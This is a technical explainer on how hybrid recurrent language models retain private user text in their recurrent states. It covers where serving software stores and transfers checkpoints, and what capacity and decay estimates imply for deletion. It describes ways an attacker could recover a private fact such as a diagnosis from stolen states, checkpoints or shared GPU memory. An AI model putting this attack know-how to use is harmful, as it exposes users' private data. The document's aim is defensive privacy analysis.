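# Leakage of earlier private text from the state of recurrent language models, and rules for stored states

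## What a recurrent model keeps of a conversation

A recurrent language model compresses the text it has processed into a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, and updates them with each new word. Most large language models have instead used attention, which stores a separate entry for every word and so needs more memory as a conversation grows. Since 2025, several developers have released large hybrid models that combine the two mechanisms. These models make long conversations cheaper to serve, but they also give the service a new kind of record about its users, which people can't read directly.

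Suppose a patient types a diagnosis of epilepsy into a clinic's assistant at the start of a session (one continuing conversation whose earlier text influences later replies). The conversation then moves on to parking and appointment times. The service saves the model's state, a set of numbers, overnight so that the patient can continue in the morning without the model reprocessing the earlier text. Can someone who obtains those numbers, or who sees only the model's later replies, recover the diagnosis? If the patient asks the clinic to remove the diagnosis, can the clinic do so and keep the rest of the session? While the state is stored, should the clinic treat it as a medical note or as a temporary file?

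There is already some reason to worry about recovery. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on small samples of the recurrent state of released hybrid models and could infer private facts even after the conversation had turned to public topics. They also note that an operator can read the written summaries some assistants keep about their users, whereas a recurrent layer produces no such record. Removing the diagnosis from the visible prompt does not change a state that already includes it.

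### Keys, values and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer uses that vector to compute three more, called the key, the value and the query. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, explain them as parts of an associative memory. The key is the cue for a piece of information, the value is the information itself, and the query is the cue used to look up information for a later token. In an example they borrow, a text contains "Hakuna Matata" and later "Hakuna" again. The second "Hakuna" matches the earlier association and retrieves "Matata", even if the phrase never appeared in the model's training data.

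Standard attention does the lookup by comparing the current query with every earlier key:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(k_i^{\top} q_t / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(k_j^{\top} q_t / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $o_t$ is the layer's output at token $t$ and $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The output is a weighted average of all the values so far, with most of the weight on values whose keys resemble the query. If the patient later asks whether it is safe to drive, the query can put a large weight on the tokens that named the diagnosis.

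To do this the layer needs every earlier key and value. Serving software keeps them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *PrefixChain* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two phases. During prefill the model processes the prompt, fills the cache and produces the first output token. During decode it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, reusing the cache and adding to it.

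The KV cache stores a separate key and value for each token in each attention layer. This matters for privacy because software can locate the entries for a particular piece of text. Software can also cut the cache off after token 39 and get exactly the cache the model had at that point, because each entry depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Deleting entries from the middle is less reliable. Later entries depend on earlier tokens, at least above the first layer, so deleting the entries for "epilepsy" can leave traces of the diagnosis in the entries that follow.

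### One block of numbers for the whole text

A recurrent layer keeps a matrix $S$ rather than a list of tokens. The matrix has one row per key component and one column per value component, and every token changes the same matrix. Fu and colleagues note that an entry in the recurrent state combines contributions from many tokens, unlike an entry in the KV cache, which identifies a token position.

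The matrix is still large. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 32 layers, 24 of them recurrent. Each recurrent layer has 32 parallel memories, called heads, and each head has keys and values of 128 components. That makes 24 × 32 × 128 × 128, or about 12.6 million numbers, regardless of how many tokens the model has read.

Several current models update these numbers by the gated delta rule, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced. In the orientation that Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, use, the rule for one head and its readout are

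$$S_t = a_t\,(I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The symbols have these jobs:

- $S_{t-1}$ and $S_t$ are the state before and after token $t$.
- $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query. The layer normally scales keys to length 1.
- $a_t$ is the decay, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole old state.
- $b_t$ is the write strength, also between 0 and 1. It sets how much of the old content under the current key goes out and how much of the new value comes in.
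- $I$ is the identity matrix, and $k_t k_t^{\top}$ picks out the part of the state that lies along the current key.
- $o_t$ is the readout, the vector that the layer passes on.

It is easier to follow as a sequence of operations. The layer fades the old state to $\bar S_t = a_t S_{t-1}$. It looks up what the faded state returns for the current key, which is $\bar S_t^{\top} k_t$. Then it compares that with the value it is supposed to store and writes in the difference, scaled by $b_t$:

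$$S_t = \bar S_t + b_t k_t\,(v_t - \bar S_t^{\top} k_t)^{\top}$$

Multiplying this out gives the rule above. If the key has length 1 and $b_t = 1$, reading the new state with the same key returns exactly $v_t$, whatever the state returned before. If $b_t = 0$, the layer writes nothing and only applies the decay. The model computes both gates from the current token using learned weights, so no operator decides which statements fade.

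### A worked example in two dimensions

In a small example, each key has two components and each value is a single number, so the whole state is a pair of numbers, starting at (0, 0). The number 5 stands for the diagnosis.

The layer first writes 5 under the key (1, 0), with $b = 1$. The state becomes (5, 0), and reading it with (1, 0) returns 5.

Next the patient asks about parking, and the layer writes 3 under the key (0, 1) with a decay of 0.9 and $b = 1$. The decay shrinks the old state to (4.5, 0). The new key is at right angles to the old one, so there is nothing stored under it to remove, and the state becomes (4.5, 3). Reading with (1, 0) now returns 4.5. The decay has slightly reduced the value stored for the diagnosis, but adding the parking question has not changed it.

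Then comes a message about an appointment, whose key, (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with both earlier keys. The layer writes 2 under it with no decay ($a = 1$) and $b = 1$. Before the write, the state returns 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.1 for this key. The value should be 2, so the layer subtracts 3.1 times the key:

$$(4.5,\ 3) - 3.1 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.64,\ 0.52)$$

Reading with (0.6, 0.8) now returns 2, as it should. Reading with (1, 0) returns 2.64, so the early fact has gone from 5 to 4.5 to 2.64. The second drop came from a collision with another key, without any decay. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, call this kind of collision interference, and it grows as a model stores more associations in the same fixed space.

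The diagnosis is still in the state, although its readout is weaker. If the patient had never typed it, the same two later writes would have left the state at (−0.24, 2.68). The difference between the two states, (2.88, −2.16), comes entirely from the diagnosis. This difference was at first only in the first number but is now in both, so setting the first number to zero would not remove it.

Could someone who steals the pair (2.64, 0.52) work back to the 5? Suppose the thief knows the keys and gates, and also knows that the last value was 2. Writing that value with $b = 1$ wiped out everything the state had held along (0.6, 0.8), so the only surviving information about the first two values lies at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6). Reading in that direction gives 1.8, which leaves one equation:

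$$0.72\,v_1 - 0.6\,v_2 = 1.8$$

If the thief knows that the parking question wrote 3, they can work out that the diagnosis is exactly 5. Without that knowledge, infinitely many pairs of values fit. But if the thief only has to choose between 5 and 6, a rough idea of the parking message could be enough, because a diagnosis of 6 would require the parking question to have written 4.2 instead of 3. Checking a short list of suspected facts against a state is much easier than recovering an unknown text from it.

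In one respect, an attacker can recover earlier text more easily from real layers than from the toy example. In the formulation of Cerruti and colleagues, $b_t$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a single update weakens the content along a key but does not fully erase it. In exact arithmetic, someone who knew a token's key, value and gates could undo its update completely. But computers round numbers, and the effects of thousands of updates accumulate, so how long a fact lasts in practice has to be measured. The toy example also holds the later keys and values fixed. In a model with many layers, the diagnosis can change what upper layers compute for the parking question, and some of its influence then enters the state under other tokens' keys.

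### How other update rules differ

The gated delta rule belongs to a family of update rules. Plain linear attention, the oldest, adds each new association to the state and never removes anything. Mamba-2 does the same but adds a decay. DeltaNet has the correction step but no decay. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has the correction step and a separate decay for each component, or channel, of the key, instead of a single one. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the three writes from the example. The KDA entries use an assumed decay of 0.5 on the first channel at the parking question, to show what a selective decay can do.

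| Rule | Update of the state | Final readout for (1, 0), where 5 went in | Final readout for (0.6, 0.8), where 2 went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$ | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Mamba-2 | $a_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$ | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| DeltaNet | $(I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top}) S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | 2.96 | 2 |
| Gated delta rule | $a_t (I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top}) S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | 2.64 | 2 |
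| KDA | $(I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | 1.36 | 2 |

The rules that only add return 7.4 or 7.1 for the newest fact, where the answer is 2, but they never subtract the old fact, so the 6.2 is the original 5 plus 0.6 × 2. The rules with a correction step return the newest fact correctly but make the older one less accurate. These results don't show that a Mamba-2 model leaks more than a KDA model, because training sets the keys and gates and can make either kind keep or lose a fact. But a measurement on one kind of layer may not hold for another.

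KDA's separate decays matter here because a layer can let most channels fade quickly and hold a few for a long time. The average fading rate is then a poor guide to how long a diagnosis in a slow channel lasts. Gated DeltaNet-2, proposed by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, goes further by splitting $b_t$ into one set of gates for erasing and another for writing.

Cerruti and colleagues use the transposed matrix, with values along the rows and keys along the columns, as does *Stuck on "A"* (2026), a study of converting an attention model to KDA. Their formulas therefore put the correction and the decay to the right of $S_{t-1}$ instead of the left, but the numbers are the same.

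### Which models have a recurrent state

Alibaba's Qwen models are probably the ones readers are most likely to encounter. Qwen3-Next, an early hybrid, came out in September 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, according to Qwen's release log. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), every generation from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 combines layers that use the gated delta rule with attention layers, typically in a three-to-one ratio. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026 as a preview of the Qwen4 design, has 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers.

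Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), which describes a combination of linear and sparse attention. Going by the preview, the linear part is most likely the gated delta rule again. The larger Qwen4-Max launched in November with closed weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026), so outside researchers cannot examine its state.

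The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced KDA in Kimi Linear in 2025. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's launch announcement (2026), and Kimi's model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. NVIDIA uses Mamba layers in its Nemotron 3 family. NVIDIA's June technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes a hybrid with 550 billion parameters, which NVIDIA calls the family's final model. IBM's Granite 4 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-H1, both from 2025, also pair Mamba-2 with attention. Falcon-H1 runs the two in parallel inside a layer. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement in an earlier model, Hymba.

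A model can have a long context window without being recurrent. DeepSeek-V4.1, for example, saves memory with compressed sparse attention, which the Kwai report describes as reusing cached keys and values across layers. This is still a KV cache, only smaller, so the evidence on recurrent states does not apply to it directly. Whether a model is recurrent is usually clear from its model card, which lists recurrent layers under names such as Gated DeltaNet, KDA, Mamba or just "linear attention".

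### What else a hybrid keeps

All the current models with a recurrent state named here are hybrids, so a saved session also holds the KV cache from their attention layers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses sparse attention, in which each query reads only about 2,000 selected positions, but LMSYS explains that the cache stays complete. Twelve layers hold an uncompressed key and value for every token in the conversation, including tokens that no later query selects. The model also stores one compressed index key for every four tokens, which it uses to select the positions each query reads.

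Recurrent layers also have a short convolution that blends each token's query, key and value with those of the immediately preceding tokens before they reach the state. Wang, Yin and colleagues note that Qwen3.8-27B therefore needs the inputs of the three preceding tokens to resume a session, and serving software saves them with the state. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps a second such history for a component that looks up common phrases, along with the ID numbers of the two most recent tokens. Those numbers can be converted directly back to text. They would reveal a diagnosis only if the service saved the session right after the patient typed it, whereas the recurrent state and the KV cache reach back to the start of the conversation.

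Finding the diagnosis in a saved session therefore does not show that the recurrent state leaked it. To isolate the recurrent state's effect, Fu and colleagues take two conversations that differ in one private instruction, move the recurrent state from one into the other, leave the KV cache in place, and check whether the model's later decision changes. They test the convolution history separately. They also cite an experiment that combined the attention cache of one context with the recurrent state of another, in which the recurrent state governed the language and persona of the replies.

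The same inventory matters when the clinic tries to delete something. If it resets the recurrent state but leaves the KV cache in place, it keeps the copy that is easier to read. Fu and colleagues cite work that recovered a user's prompt from the cache of a single attention layer alone. If the clinic clears the cache but keeps using the recurrent state, the diagnosis may still influence the next reply, and no token position remains to show where that influence came from.

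## Where copies of the state are stored and who can reach them

The clinic has to find every copy of the state before it can delete or protect the diagnosis. One conversation can leave dozens of copies, some of which last milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU), while others stay in storage after the patient closes the chat.

Serving software stores many copies of the recurrent state because each token overwrites the state in place. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) explains that the software therefore can't cut the state back to an earlier point the way it can with a KV cache. Instead, it has to save a copy, called a checkpoint, at every point it may need to return to.

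The software often reuses saved states. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, it loads the state saved at the end of that shared beginning and processes only the rest. This happens at every turn of a chat. With coding agents it happens at less predictable points, because they edit or hide old tool outputs to save space, and the software then has to go back to just before the first change. Wang and colleagues, who built the PrefixChain caching system, examined 256 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software. Each task had 49 distinct recovery positions on average, and one had 109. Each saved state takes about 75 MiB (mebibytes, roughly a million bytes each) for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 MiB for Kimi K3, so saving the state at 49 positions would take about 3.6 GiB for the Qwen model.

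An early checkpoint can also show an early fact more clearly than the final state does. In the two-number example, the thief needed to know the parking value to recover the 5 from the final state. A checkpoint saved just after the patient typed the diagnosis holds (5, 0), so the thief can read the 5 directly. Fading and interference protect the diagnosis only if nobody has kept an earlier checkpoint.

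### Copies in GPU memory

SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, saves checkpoints of a model's state at regular intervals during generation and at the boundaries between chunks of a prompt. LMSYS (2026) describes this for Qwen3.8. Several requests can share a checkpoint, so SGLang copies it into a private slot before a request changes it. A resumed session therefore starts with two copies of the state, the checkpoint and a private copy that changes with every token.

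Sharing a checkpoint does not by itself expose the diagnosis. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes how SGLang finds checkpoints through an index of token sequences. A stranger would have to send the same conversation, diagnosis included, to match the patient's checkpoint. But the index is made of token IDs, so it is also a readable copy of the conversation. An attacker who can read all of the serving program's memory can read the index and does not need to decode a recurrent state. Decoding is useful to an attacker who obtains the state without the index.

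Speculative decoding adds more short-lived copies. The software predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects one, the software has to go back to the state before that token, so vLLM, another open-source serving program, keeps a separate state for every predicted token.

*ReplaySSM* avoids most of these copies. It leaves an older state in place and puts each new token's key, value and gates in a small buffer beside it. For a Mamba-2 layer, the output at most steps comes directly from the two:

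$$o_t = \bar a_t\, S_0^{\top} q_t + \sum_{j=1}^{t} s_{j,t}\,(k_j^{\top} q_t)\, v_j$$

Here $S_0$ is the older state, $\bar a_t$ is the total decay since then, and $s_{j,t}$ is the decayed write strength of buffered token $j$. When the buffer fills, the software folds its contents into $S_0$ and clears it. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, and speculative decoding ran at 1.87 to 1.96 times the speed of vLLM's standard decoding.

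This leaves fewer full states to steal, but the newest tokens keep separate entries until the buffer empties, as they would in a KV cache. If the patient has just typed the diagnosis, a thief could examine the entries for the diagnosis itself instead of a mixture. By the next morning, the diagnosis would normally be in $S_0$.

### Cheap checkpoints

Until now, memory has limited how many checkpoints a service can keep. Wang and colleagues ran up to 128 SWE-agent sessions at once with Marconi, the best of the existing caching methods they compared. Marconi kept an average of 86 checkpoints, fewer than one per session.

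PrefixChain makes them much smaller by treating successive states like frames of a video. It stores a self-contained compressed state every 4,096 tokens. At every 256 tokens in between, it stores only a compressed version of the difference

$$R_i = S_i - \gamma_i\, \hat S_{i-1}$$

where $S_i$ is the state at checkpoint $i$, $\hat S_{i-1}$ is the previous state as rebuilt from the compressed records, and $\gamma_i$ is the total decay between the two. The checkpoints shrank by a factor of 31.3 on Kimi Linear, 50.5 on Qwen3.5-9B and 55.7 on Qwen3.8-27B. At the last of these rates, all 49 checkpoints for an average SWE-agent task would fit in about 66 MiB, which is less than a single uncompressed one.

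Wang and colleagues' design affects privacy, although they did not study it. A difference record mostly describes how the state changed over 256 tokens. In the toy example, subtracting the faded first checkpoint from the second gives (4.5, 3) − 0.9 × (5, 0) = (0, 3), which is the parking message alone. The separation is less clean when keys overlap, because the difference then also includes the removal of older content. Still, someone who steals a whole chain of records gets the conversation's effects piece by piece, which is probably easier to work with than one final mixture.

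Deletion is also harder. When a checkpoint falls out of use, PrefixChain removes it from the index so that new requests can't use it, but keeps its compressed state in memory for as long as later checkpoints depend on it.

It isn't clear how much of an early fact survives the compression. Models that resumed from compressed checkpoints scored within about two points of the uncompressed versions on tests of finding facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. But the models' attention layers still had an ordinary KV cache and could have supplied the answers.

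### Copies outside the GPU

When GPU memory runs out, SGLang can move checkpoints to the server's main memory and then to an external store that several machines can share. LMSYS tested this with a 500 GiB external store and Inkling-Small, a model with recurrent layers. After 30 rounds of conversation with 64 clients, the cache still covered 96.8% of the tokens in the prompts. This helps speed, but it also means the system still had reusable copies of almost everything the clients had sent.

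According to LMSYS, closing a session removes its claim on its cache entries but does not immediately delete them. When SGLang needs space in GPU or main memory, it prioritizes unclaimed entries for removal. This priority does not apply to the external store. How long a copy lasts there depends on the store's settings and the operator's retention rules.

The application sends the complete prompt at every turn, and SGLang matches its prefix against the stored checkpoints. If the clinic removes the diagnosis, the prompt no longer matches any checkpoint made after the diagnosis appeared, so SGLang goes back to an earlier one and processes the remaining text again. The next reply doesn't use the old state, but the checkpoints that include the diagnosis stay in the cache until something displaces them.

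### Transfers between machines

Many services run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the state has to cross a network. Lucchesi and Hu describe the steps in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*. The prefill machine processes the prompt and registers its memory for remote access. The decode machine then reads the finished state directly from that memory. Both machines hold a copy until the decode machine notifies the prefill machine that it can free the blocks.

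Data moves from the prefill machine to the decode machine in blocks. An attention block holds the keys and values for a limited group of tokens, while a recurrent block is "a complete state snapshot". Someone who intercepts one attention block therefore learns about one stretch of text, whereas a recurrent block contains a layer's summary of the whole conversation. If the decode machine spreads the model over more GPUs than the prefill machine does, each decode GPU reads only its own slice. The transfer procedure includes no encryption step, so confidentiality depends on the network's security.

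The first version of vLLM's transfer handled Mamba-2 and left Gated DeltaNet for later. vLLM (2026) covered the transfer of Gated DeltaNet state in August. SGLang's transfers for Qwen3.8 also include the KV cache and internal values of the draft model, which makes the guesses in speculative decoding. LMSYS explains that when the two machines divide the attention layers differently, SGLang first gathers the pieces in a temporary GPU buffer. This creates another copy. Lucchesi and Hu designed vLLM's transfer to avoid such a buffer.

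### Session files on a local computer

If the clinic runs the model on its own computer, the copies may be ordinary files. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, can save a session to disk, and the commit *llama : session saving and reloading for hybrid models* added this for hybrid models. By default, each session becomes one file, according to MinIO's *llama.cpp + MemKV*, the documentation for a commercial storage add-on. The add-on splits sessions into chunks and stores identical chunks only once, so deleting one session may not remove chunks that another still uses. Any routine backup of the folder holding the saved sessions also copies the state.

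llama.cpp also keeps checkpoints in memory, for the same reason as the large servers. A proposed fix on GitHub describes what happened when the server tried to remove the end of a recurrent state and could not. It discarded everything it had cached, including the checkpoint it had just restored, and processed the full prompt again. This was slow, although it did leave fewer old copies around.

### A state in another model

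A thief needs a model that can use the stolen state, but it may not have to be the model that produced the state. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on 4,096 tokens and then moved its state into Qwen3.5-9B, which had not processed those tokens. The models differ in size and weights, but their recurrent states have the same shape, so Villani could copy the recurrent state and the convolution history unchanged. The KV cache worked better when translated with a fitted linear map.

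Villani measured how well the larger model predicted the next 64 tokens of 64 books, using average log-loss, where lower is better:

| What the 9B model received | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.246 |
| Translated KV cache only | 3.115 |
| Translated KV cache plus the copied recurrent state and convolution history | 2.291 |
| The text itself | 2.161 |

Most of the benefit came from the recurrent layers' data, although the experiment did not separate the recurrent state from the convolution history. Copying this data unchanged worked better than a learned translation, which gave 2.368. A complete translated state from the wrong book gave 3.316, which was worse than using no state, so a misplaced state affects what the receiving model predicts. In a second experiment, on web documents, a small trained correction gave the larger model 91.8% of the benefit of reading the text itself.

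The evidence covers transfer in one direction between two closely related models. It is based on average prediction rather than recovery of a particular fact, so it doesn't show whether a diagnosis could be recovered after the transfer. For the clinic's inventory, the transferred state still counts as another copy, and deleting the original does not delete the copy in the second model.

### Leftover states in reused memory

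Serving software divides GPU memory into blocks and gives a block to a new request once the previous request no longer needs it. In vLLM, recurrent and attention layers share the same pool of blocks, so memory that held one patient's recurrent state may next hold part of another patient's KV cache. In 2026, developers reported several faults in this reuse. The reports on recurrent models show corrupted output, but none shows another user's text in a reply.

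One fault made Qwen3.5-397B-A17B less accurate the longer the server ran. vadiklyutiy (2026), in *Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU*, traced it to recurrent states stored as 32-bit numbers. When an attention layer reused the memory and read the leftover bits in a smaller format, some became NaN, the marker for an invalid number. The attention code multiplied unused positions by zero to cancel them, but zero times NaN is still NaN, and the error spread to every request that shared the block.

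vLLM merged a fix on March 10. On hybrid models it now fills attention blocks with zeros when it allocates them, at a cost of about 1% of a large prefill step. An earlier draft of the fix cleared blocks as soon as a request released them, which broke prefix caching, because a later request might still want the contents. So the old numbers stay in GPU memory until the block gets a new use. vLLM does not clear blocks for recurrent layers even then, since those layers overwrite the whole state anyway.

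minosfuture (2026), in *Fix Mamba state corruption from referencing stale block table entries*, dealt with a model that returned replies made of token number zero. When one group of GPUs finished its work before the others, vLLM gave it a dummy request to keep the groups in step, and the dummy could point to the recurrent state of a finished request. The fix, merged on March 24, clears the pointer when a request ends, not the state itself.

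The cause of another fault is unsettled. Yu (2026), in *Fix mamba cache mode null-block padding*, reported garbled text from LFM2, a hybrid model by Liquid AI, and blamed a placeholder block that all requests share. Turning off prefix caching stopped the problem. However, a reviewer could find the placeholder in use only while vLLM was recording its GPU operations in advance, not while it was serving requests, and Yu's later traces showed a similar pattern. The proposed fix closed in June after months of inactivity. Another proposal, by Josephasafg (2026), also closed. It addressed a different problem, in which vLLM cached recurrent states before they were complete and later requests loaded them.

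The one explicit claim of disclosure concerns attention models. After the March fix, vLLM still did not clear blocks for models without recurrent layers. In *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, Zyz3366 (2026) wrote that one user's conversation could therefore appear verbatim in another user's reply. The evidence was that identical requests produced different outputs from run to run. In *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec*, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org reproduced these differences fully in two recorded workloads and partly in a third, but did not show any leaked text.

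OSV, a public vulnerability database, rates the claimed vulnerability as low severity in *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) and lists the vulnerability's existence as disputed. The entry quotes an outside explanation that the differences come from rounding when the server groups requests differently. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* rates it as moderate and lists information disclosure as a possible result. The patch from ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org and AjAnubolu's earlier patch, *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models* (2026), were both still open at mid-year.

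Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, give better evidence that content can cross between requests. They sent vLLM and SGLang many overlapping requests to a small attention-only model, and the programs' developers confirmed seven faults in which requests corrupted or shared each other's data. In one, a reply contained a value copied from a different request. The prompts were synthetic, so no real user's text leaked. If the same kind of mistake loaded the wrong recurrent checkpoint, the model would continue from another session's entire history.

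### Who can see what

The table covers the people who might try to learn the diagnosis. A co-tenant is another customer whose requests run on the same servers. An insider works for the operator but has access to only some of its systems. A local attacker has an account or a malicious program on the computer that runs the model.

Partial states are common because large models run on several GPUs, each holding only some of the heads. Some services return probability scores with their replies. These scores are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and anyone with a complete session state and the model's weights can compute them for any text. Co-tenants can also time replies to find out whether the server has already cached a prefix, but power measurements usually require access to the machine. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* covers the timing method.

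| Observer | Full state | Partial state | Probability scores | Text | Timing or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, or anyone else who opens the session | No | No | If the service returns them | Visible messages and new replies | Timing of replies |
| Co-tenant | Only through a software fault | Only through a software fault | For their own requests | Their own, barring a fault | Timing, including signs of a cached prefix |
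| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Insider | With access to the checkpoint store | With access to one GPU or network link | With access to the model | With access to logs or the cache index | Depends on their role |
| Thief of a disk image | If it contains whole session files | If the session is spread over several disks | Offline, with the full session state and the model's weights | If it contains logs or token IDs | No |
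| Local attacker | If they can read session files or the program's memory | If they can read only some of these | If they can query the session or load its saved state | If they can read the chat history | Usually both |

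## How much early text a state can hold, and for how long

Before attacking or cleaning a saved session, the clinic can estimate how much of the diagnosis the session's recurrent state might still contain. The size of the state sets an upper limit. Decay gates and collisions between keys lower that limit, and tests on trained models show how much of the remaining capacity the models use.

### Raw size

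The recurrent state that Fu and colleagues extracted from Qwen3.5-2B has 4,718,592 numbers in 18 recurrent layers, or about 75 million bits at 16 bits per number. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 takes about 18 bits, so a perfectly efficient code could fit about 4.2 million tokens in the state. A chat about a diagnosis, parking and appointment times might be a few thousand tokens long, so the state's size alone doesn't imply that the later messages pushed the diagnosis out.

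A recurrent layer is nowhere near a perfectly efficient code, though, because its associations interfere with one another.

### How many associations fit

In the two-number example, two keys at right angles filled the state, so the appointment message interfered with both. Larger states also fill up. According to *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), a state with $d$-dimensional keys can separate at most $d$ mutually orthogonal keys, or 128 for each head of the Qwen model. *CARVE* (2026) includes a theorem that once a head has filled all these slots, every further write corrupts at least one existing association. Each token writes to every head, so a conversation can pass 128 writes within its first paragraph or two.

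That limit applies to exact storage, and a model can often recall a fact from an inexact copy. In a space with many dimensions, far more than 128 keys can be nearly at right angles, and each then disturbs the others only slightly. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that small trained Mamba models work this way, much like a hash table. For a simplified one-layer model, they derived the chance of recalling a stored fact:

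$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aF+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

$F$ is the number of facts in the text, $V$ the vocabulary size, $N$ the number of key components and $D$ the length of a token's vector. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ is 1 for a single question at the end of the text. The first term compares the strength of the right answer with the noise from the other facts. The second term grows with the number of wrong answers that could outscore the right one because of this noise.

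With $N = D = 128$ and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives a 98% chance of recall with 370 facts in the text, 50% with about 1,050 and 16% with about 2,080. Recall therefore declines gradually, beginning well above 128 facts. The theory covers a linear version of Mamba without gates, but full Mamba models followed the same curve once Koren and colleagues adjusted the constant $a$ to fit.

The trained model's raw state looked random, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary with the model's own weights produced a readable table of the stored pairs. This was a toy model given only random pairs. The projection requires the model's weights, but anyone can download those for an open model.

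Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured capacity in layers closer to those in current hybrids. They trained small models to read random key-value pairs and return the value for each key. A state of $S$ numbers held about $S/32$ pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 and about $S/36$ with one of 32,768. The number of parameters and the division into heads mattered much less. A single DeltaNet layer, trained with the state size they use in a 340-million-parameter language model, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens.

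These results imply that a state can return roughly 0.4 bits per 16-bit number stored, because each value in the smaller vocabulary is one of 4,096 tokens (12 bits) and takes 32 numbers to store. At this rate, the whole Qwen3.5-2B state could return about 1.9 million bits, or roughly 100,000 tokens. This estimate is generous because it assumes that all 18 layers store different things and that the model was trained only on recall. Even a tenth of this estimate would be enough to hold the clinic's whole chat.

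### How fast a fact fades

Decay is easier to estimate. If a head's gate stays at $a$, the fraction of a fact that survives $n$ later tokens is $a^n$:

| Gate | Tokens until half is left | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% | Practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% | 66% |

Very small differences in the gate determine whether the diagnosis lasts for a paragraph or for the whole session. Gates change with every token, so for an actual conversation the operator should record them and multiply them separately for each head, from the diagnosis to the save. An average over heads can mislead, as an average over KDA's channels can. If 99 heads retain 1.7% and one retains 66%, the average is only 2.3%.

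The gated delta rule loses information in a second way, since each write removes part of whatever already lies along its key. Suppose the later keys point in random directions in 128 dimensions. On average, a write of strength $b$ then leaves a fraction

$$1 - \frac{2b - b^2}{128}$$

of the squared size of an old fact's contribution. After 1,000 writes at full strength, about 2% of the contribution's size is left, even without any decay. After 1,000 writes at $b = 0.1$, about 48% is left. Real keys are not random, and a trained model can protect a fact by writing weakly or by steering later keys away from it. The DeltaNet layer that recalled 3,442 pairs must have done something like this, because thousands of full-strength writes in random directions would have erased nearly everything.

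A remainder of 1.7% may still be harmful. Decay shrinks a contribution without changing its direction, so someone who knows the gate values can scale it back up. Doing so also amplifies the interference from newer text, which varies with the conversation.

### Models that never learn to forget

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the gate values used, and in some models the gates remove very little from the state. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, and other layers had similar heads.

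Their explanation is that the state was too large for the training texts. If everything in a text fits in the state, the model can predict well without discarding anything, so training never rewards it for forgetting. They trained models of several sizes on texts of different lengths and fed them prompts of a million tokens to see which ones stayed stable. The training length a model needed to learn to forget rose linearly with state size, by about 5,000 tokens for every additional million numbers in the state. They also trained a model on texts of only 512 tokens. It could handle longer texts early in training but lost this ability as training went on.

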